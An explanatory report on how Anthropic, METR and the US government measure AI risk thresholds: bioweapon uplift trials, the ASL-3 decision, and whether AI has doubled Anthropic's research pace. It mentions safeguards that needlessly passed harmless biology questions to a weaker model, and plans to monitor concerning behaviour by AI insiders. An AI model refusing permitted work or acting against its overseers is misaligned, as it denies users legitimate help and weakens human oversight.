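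A planning trial adds human users. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans, and the control group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Every participant still made critical mistakes. A written plan also leaves out all the hands-on work, and Anthropic regards such trials as much weaker proxies for real attacks.

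A laboratory trial is the closest test of the actual harm, because participants do the physical work themselves, using harmless material. Testing the remaining steps to a working weapon would be unethical. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial that the company ran in 2024 with eight people, which found no evidence that Claude helped them. The tasks were basic, and even the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, so there was little for a model to improve. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial with human users only for Anthropic, and it is the planning trial, not the laboratory one.

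### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not used for any earlier model. These protections include tighter security against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are AI models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections.

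Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it had not concluded that the model had done so. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as precautionary and allows for a return to ordinary protections if further tests clear the model. Some outside testers had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had also decided, after its previous release, to introduce the protections before it was sure it needed them, so that it could improve them in use. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when the risk was unclear.

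Opus 4 passed on the planning trial's main figure, with a ratio of 2.53 against a threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the threshold to clear the model. That was sensible, because the system card gives each group's average a margin of 13 percentage points. If both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12).

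The trial could not have reached the upper line's ratio of five. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it means a gap of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gap was 75. In that case, the trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but could not place it above the upper line.

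### Reversing the burden of proof

The more familiar standard requires a developer to add safeguards once the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, while "cannot rule out" requires them unless the evidence shows that it has not. If a model's uplift has a range of plausible values, the familiar standard requires safeguards when the low end is above the threshold, and "cannot rule out" requires them when the high end is. Opus 4's rough range was 1.3 to 6.3. With a threshold of 2.8, the familiar standard would have required no added safeguards, while "cannot rule out" required ASL-3.

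The choice of standard also determines whether weak evidence helps or hurts the developer. A small trial gives a wide range of plausible values, so it rarely proves anything. That suits a developer that has to act only on proof of danger. A developer that has to act unless it can show safety has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

The "cannot rule out" standard produces extra false alarms, and these become more common once tests saturate. Developers used to rule out danger by pointing to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. A co-author of the later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), observes that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so developers can no longer use them to rule out danger. An alarm under this standard may therefore reflect the limits of the tests more than the model's capabilities.

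The stricter safeguards had fairly small downsides here, since Anthropic still released the model, but they did inconvenience users somewhat. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later model that passed many harmless health and biology questions to a weaker one. An update reduced these handovers by about 85%, which suggests that most of them had been unnecessary.

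OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out such help to novices, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Each company made that judgment itself. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that thresholds need safety margins for uncertainty and that governments, academics and civil society should help set them.

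Full publication, one of the requirements for vetting, is harder to meet here than for other indicators. Anthropic withholds some of its biological thresholds and results, and the attack scenarios behind them, to avoid helping attackers, but it shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. Readers of the system card can see the 2.8 line but can't check the analysis that produced it. Soon after the release, Ho and Berg, of Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether developers' tests actually measure the risk of amateurs making biological weapons.

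### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

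The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. All of them received four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

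Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They started with a pipetting exercise, followed by three core tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The final task was measuring RNA.

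Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome, which was completion of all three core tasks. They registered the statistical plan later, but before they knew who was in which group, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know either.

Four of the 77 people who had AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

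The secondary outcomes were success rates on the individual tasks, and none differed significantly between the full groups. Cell culture came closest to significance, at 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25. A standard approximation from the counts gives an interval of about 0.97 to 1.60 for that ratio. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, so it loses some of the protection random assignment gives.

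Other results also leaned towards the group with AI models, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the last four tasks and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as suggesting a positive trend.

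Participants didn't find the models especially useful. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The group with models considered them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, and those who used them more did no better at cell culture. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

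### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result could easily have been reversed. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% to 6.6%. The interval includes effects ranging from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They estimated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed a real effect of that size. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the usual formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

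The low numbers are more informative about how often novices succeed at all. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate with mid-2025 models is unlikely to be above 13%. Forecasters had expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results beforehand. Hong and colleagues report that the predicted success rates were 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial was therefore a prospective test of the common belief about what these models could do for novices, and the results contradicted it. Almost no other AI indicator has been tested this way.

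A low success rate doesn't establish safety. If 5% of novices can finish such work, with or without AI, the danger depends on how many people try, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

### Was the 2025 alarm false?

The trial matched the wording of Anthropic's threshold fairly well. Its participants had about the level of training the threshold describes, and they could use Opus 4 itself without the classifiers. The strongest argument that the alarm was false is that these participants got no detectable help in completing the work.

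Models of the same generation appeared far more helpful on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on computers, some with models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The low end of this interval is just above the high end of the laboratory trial's. The two studies measured different things, but the gap between their results is too large to attribute to chance, and it counts against treating high scores on computer-based tasks as evidence of laboratory skill.

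Anthropic's own threshold leads to a similar conclusion. It allowed an uplift of up to 2.8, and the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval is 2.62, so the result would have cleared the models even under the "cannot rule out" standard. The comparison is loose because Anthropic set the threshold for scores on written plans, while the trial counted people who finished a set of tasks. Still, a laboratory result is better evidence about laboratory work than a written plan is.

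Calling this a false alarm overstates Anthropic's claim, which was only that it could not rule the danger out. That claim was true in May 2025, given the wide margins of error in its planning trial. Evidence from nine months later can show that the precaution was unnecessary, but not that Anthropic was wrong to take it at the time.

The opposing reading is that the trial tested old models, inexperienced users and a narrow set of tasks. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to METR. The users had only brief training, and 40% of those given access to models never uploaded a photograph. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, so people were leaving useful advice unused. Both findings suggest that more practised users would get more out of the same models.

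The narrowness of the tasks is a weaker objection, because it may also have made success look easier than it is. Participants didn't have to combine their work into a single project, obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' chat logs and notebooks to find out why they had failed at molecular cloning. In the original analysis, 56 people with LLM access were counted as having requested the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. The new analysis found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

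Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, which is the strongest reason not to apply the trial's result to current models. The hands-on barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 still failed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) nevertheless warns biosecurity professionals against relying on lab inexperience for protection.

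The two readings are compatible. Alarm about Opus 4 helping novices in the laboratory was probably premature, but the trial that supports this conclusion offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026. Only another trial could replace it, and no laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have reported results by early December. METR reports that the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

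### Two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic judges that the model has the CB-1 capability, which is a firmer finding than the one on Opus 4, when it said only that it couldn't rule the capability out. It holds its overall judgement "with some uncertainty". The company released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1.

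In 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it was uncertain whether its model had crossed the lower threshold. In 2026, it relied on its best estimate and treated the model as below CB-2, the higher threshold. *Section 2*, an outside summary of an April 2026 system card, reports that Anthropic's revised policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. That may explain the change, but the cost-of-error rule gives more reason to apply the cautious 2025 standard to CB-2 than to the lower threshold, because the consequences of crossing CB-2 are worse.

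The evidence on CB-2 is also thinner. A trial with novices can't show whether a model replaces a rare expert. In its post, METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Meanwhile, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can do some biological design work on their own and let experts test far more designs.

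In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. Anthropic again made the Fable version available to everyone with biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the judgement but asks what score would have changed it and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability.

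Without an agreed passing score, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold or whether Anthropic would treat the next one the same way. The possibility of a sudden jump in capability is harder to address. Part of the case for ASL-3 in 2025 was that Opus 4 did clearly better than the model before it. Such comparisons give useful warning when each model is a little more capable than the last. If a single model went from well below CB-2 to well above it, the developer would get no earlier warning and would have to rely on tests with no agreed passing score to detect the change.

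## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A new model is more likely to be far ahead of the previous one if AI has sped up the research behind it. METR warns that extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly if AI substantially accelerated AI development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and in November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

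The threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's research, so its error rates are even harder to measure than those of a test on models. An evaluator can at least try a test on 20 harmless models and count the false alarms, but the threshold can only be checked against Anthropic's own history, which includes perhaps one change of pace so far.

### Two years of progress in one

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes Anthropic's policy and filings, describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is full automation, meaning a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem close to this.

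The other is a doubled pace of improvement, which means making the progress in one year that would take two at the baseline pace. Several conditions apply:

- Anthropic must compare the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
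- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Comparing new progress with the fastest extended progress keeps a slow baseline from making a speedup look larger. Suppose a capability score rose by an average of 12 points a year before AI helped, but by 16 a year in its best extended period. A new pace of 24 points a year would be twice the average but only 1.5 times the best. The condition about the cause is much weaker, because "plausible" and "substantial" aren't quantified. AI also need not have doubled the pace by itself.

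AI can double the pace of progress long before it fully automates research, if it makes human researchers fast enough. The policy also distinguishes doubled progress from doubled staff productivity. Suppose AI speeds up work that takes up a share *s* of a project's time by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then runs 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. If researchers write code 12 times as fast, but coding took only half the project's time and waiting for training runs took the other half, the project runs about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

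Faster work may not speed up progress by the same amount. METR had thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute.

### What meeting it triggers

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to work towards what it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record critical AI-development activity and use AI to search for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic has warned investors that, as Claude does more of the company's work, it may lose track of processes that people then find hard to understand and control.

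According to Zinner, Anthropic also plans to do ambitious security research and to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings. It aims to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Its risk reports, which would be subject to outside review, would describe progress on these plans.

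None of this requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The policy's third version dropped the earlier promise to pause. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

False alarms do little harm when the response they trigger is weak. If the burden of better record-keeping and security research is small compared with the loss they might prevent, Anthropic should begin both even when it thinks a doubling is fairly unlikely. But a correct alarm also achieves less than it would have under the old promise, because research can continue at the pace that set off the alarm.

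### Task tests, surveys and lines of code

Anthropic could try to measure acceleration by testing how well its models do research tasks, but METR has observed that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). CoBench, another candidate, has a mark at 85%, which is useful only if someone has shown that research speeds up near that score rather than at 70% or 95%.

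A test of what a model can do alone also misses most of the current speedup. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI accelerates research mainly by assisting people. A model could fail every such test and still help its users enough to double the pace of research.

Staff surveys cover that assistance, but people are poor judges of it. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster Anthropic's best internal model made their own work. The average answer in October 2026 was about 12 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals' work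 isn't the same as speeding up the company.

Code output is easier to count, and Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merges into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), so the count per engineer partly measures how much Claude writes.

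An index of how much research AI carries out, such as the R&D Automation Index, would be closer to the cause of any acceleration, but it is hard to convert into a pace. In the formula above, if AI does its share of the work almost instantly, research goes 2 times as fast when that share is 50%, 2.2 times at 55%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. An error of five percentage points in the share can therefore change the estimated pace by about 11% near 50% but by a factor of two near 90%.

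Extrapolating automation data is even riskier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI that builds better AI, Mowshowitz quotes an attempt by Benjamin Todd. Todd extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that AI will automate the last and hardest parts of research as steadily as it did the earlier ones.

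### How a change of slope becomes a multiplier

The measurement given the most weight publicly is the trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

The pace of progress is the slope of a line drawn through a plot of each model's score against its date. The acceleration multiplier is the slope after a chosen date divided by the slope before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score rose from 100 to 119 over 19 months, or one point a month, and then from 119 to 142 over the next 12 months, or 1.92 points a month. The multiplier would be 1.92. At the old pace, the last 23 points would have taken 23 months, so the company made nearly two years of progress in 12 months.

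A single jump in the score can look like a lasting change of pace. If one good idea had added 11 points at once and the score had otherwise kept rising by a point a month, it would also have gained 23 points in that year, but it would gain only 12 the next. An analyst needs scores from later models to tell the two apart.

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026. Its trend line through models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, putting it about five months ahead. But the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was less capable than Mythos Preview and scored within the old trend's error bars. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once without speeding up, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

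The result also depends on the baseline. In the invented example, if the earlier period had been unusually slow and a fair baseline was 1.3 points a month, the multiplier would fall from 1.92 to about 1.5. METR says its own estimate could be too high, in part because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally slow. It is also concerned that AECI favours tasks with easily checked answers. The estimate could also be too low, because AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects, and some growth rates may have risen again recently.

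### METR's May review

METR examined Anthropic's account of its own acceleration three times in 2026. The May review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, namely its own evaluations of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

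Most of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, which matters in a small sample. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the danger of a large speedup before it. It recommended a better survey and more leading indicators, which change before progress does.

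METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as Anthropic had issued it and one that took account of corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Readers could therefore see both the original faults and the corrections, much as they could in IASPEI's files on earthquake precursors. But the review was late, because a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, already existed, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that its findings do not apply to that model.

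### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

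METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is below two, but no measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two. A reader of the public version could have assumed an acceleration of 1.3, with no way to learn that Anthropic's own figure was within 2% of the threshold. Including the estimate and its margin of error would have prevented the misunderstanding.

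METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which they described as an early warning. Zinner notes that, according to the same review, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

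The review appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered. METR refers to three unreleased Anthropic models as Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. By the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed the threshold, Anthropic had at least two newer ones.

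### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's third examination was much more extensive. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the results on the same day as the August review. Anthropic didn't pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access at length. The evaluators saw:

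- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models;
- figures for headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents;
- staff surveys and internal forecasts for a future model;
- internal documents on research that AI had contributed autonomously.

They also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with the two researchers they believed knew the most at Anthropic about measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, but METR got most of what it requested. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The newest scores therefore come from Anthropic itself, and they are the most useful ones for distinguishing a jump from a change of pace.

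METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures behind this judgement vary a good deal.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI trend since October 2025, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
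| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models used to fit the line. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these fit the data about equally well. A threshold of two falls inside both ranges, so the benchmark data are not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

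Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Benchmarks may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Anthropic had published a multiplier of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae. The multiplier could change again when the next models are included.

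### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. It estimated AI's share at perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

If the total acceleration is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% clearly satisfies that. METR's central figures would fall short if the policy required AI to double progress by itself.

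The interviews gave mixed support. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

METR's public conclusion is the view of most of the staff on the project. METR reports considerable uncertainty and disagreement among them, even after they had seen the private evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

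The result also contradicted an earlier forecast by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. One missed forecast is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it suggests that METR's findings were not obvious in advance.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. This is relevant to the policy's last condition, that the trend should seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. METR had little confidence in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

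### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and indicate where its findings depended on the redacted material.

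The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Readers can therefore see the AECI trend, which is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly threefold acceleration, but not most of the evidence that led METR to settle on about twofold.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors' work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, which would worsen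 the risk METR was studying. He thought Anthropic had made the right call and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

There is a good safety reason for the redactions, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could help less careful developers accelerate too. But Anthropic's commercial interest would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell whether a passage was removed because it was dangerous or because it would help competitors.

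METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons. It wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", given how much is at stake. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Critics of METR's figure can reanalyse only part of the evidence behind it, whereas critics of the VAN earthquake predictions had the telegrams and the earthquake catalogue, so they could recalculate the group's success rate under other rules.

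Relying on the evaluator's judgement makes its independence more important. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, midway through the project Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about this.

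A newer arrangement gives Anthropic less power over what METR publishes. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the company has given up its right to block METR's assessments. It may still ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. That would help readers distinguish safety concerns from commercial secrecy, as long as Anthropic doesn't interpret "model architecture" to include most of its research methods.

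### A threshold met in expectation

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the company's prospectus with the latest system card.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
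| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

Anthropic based the final version on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on observations of current models. It also deleted a line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

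The last two rows can both be true, because the system card concerns one model, while the determination concerns the pace of improvement across models, including some that do not exist yet. The policy requires outside review when a model has crossed the research threshold, so it is unclear whether review is required when the company has met the threshold but no particular model has.

Anthropic acts on expectations because much of its evidence, according to the prospectus, "is derived from lagging indicators", which change after the thing they measure. AECI is a lagging indicator because a model gets a score only after researchers have done the work that improved it. Surveys, automation data and forecasts can change before the pace of progress does, but they are less closely tied to it.

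The delay can be long. Suppose research speeds up so that scores rise by two points a month instead of one, and that models normally score within five points of the trend. After three months, the best model would be three points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. After six months, it would be six points above, enough to suggest a change. By then the company would have made a year's progress in six months. The months between a research advance and a finished model add to the delay.

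Acting on a forecast avoids this wait, and acting early is easy to justify because this trigger has mild consequences. But outsiders can check even less than they could with METR's estimate. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's report.

Anthropic could still turn the determination into a prospective test by publishing the AECI scores it expects over the next year, with dates and margins of error. Anyone could later compare them with the results. Anthropic could identify the models by date alone, without revealing how it plans to build them.

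Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis of its pace, where it stood under the policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. When Zinner looked a week later, Anthropic's newsroom had no separate announcement of the determination, and the latest dated entry on its policy page was the August risk report.

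## The US cyber benchmark and the shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic published its threshold for AI-accelerated research but redacted much of the evidence on whether it had reached that threshold. The US government has published neither the threshold nor the results for its own AI indicator, a classified benchmark of hacking ability. In June 2026, weeks before that benchmark was due, the government also made Anthropic withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, without saying what standard the model had failed.

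### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company shared it only with selected organizations. These organizations used it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement started the policy process that led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

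The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since the partners get the model first. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it.

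Developers may refuse to hand over a model early, but they can't opt out of the designation. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who warned that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Supporters value the arrangement mainly for early warning. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as an "early look" at powerful models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also says that early access could help agencies find problems sooner, but notes that the order never defines "covered frontier model". It adds that the arrangement could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

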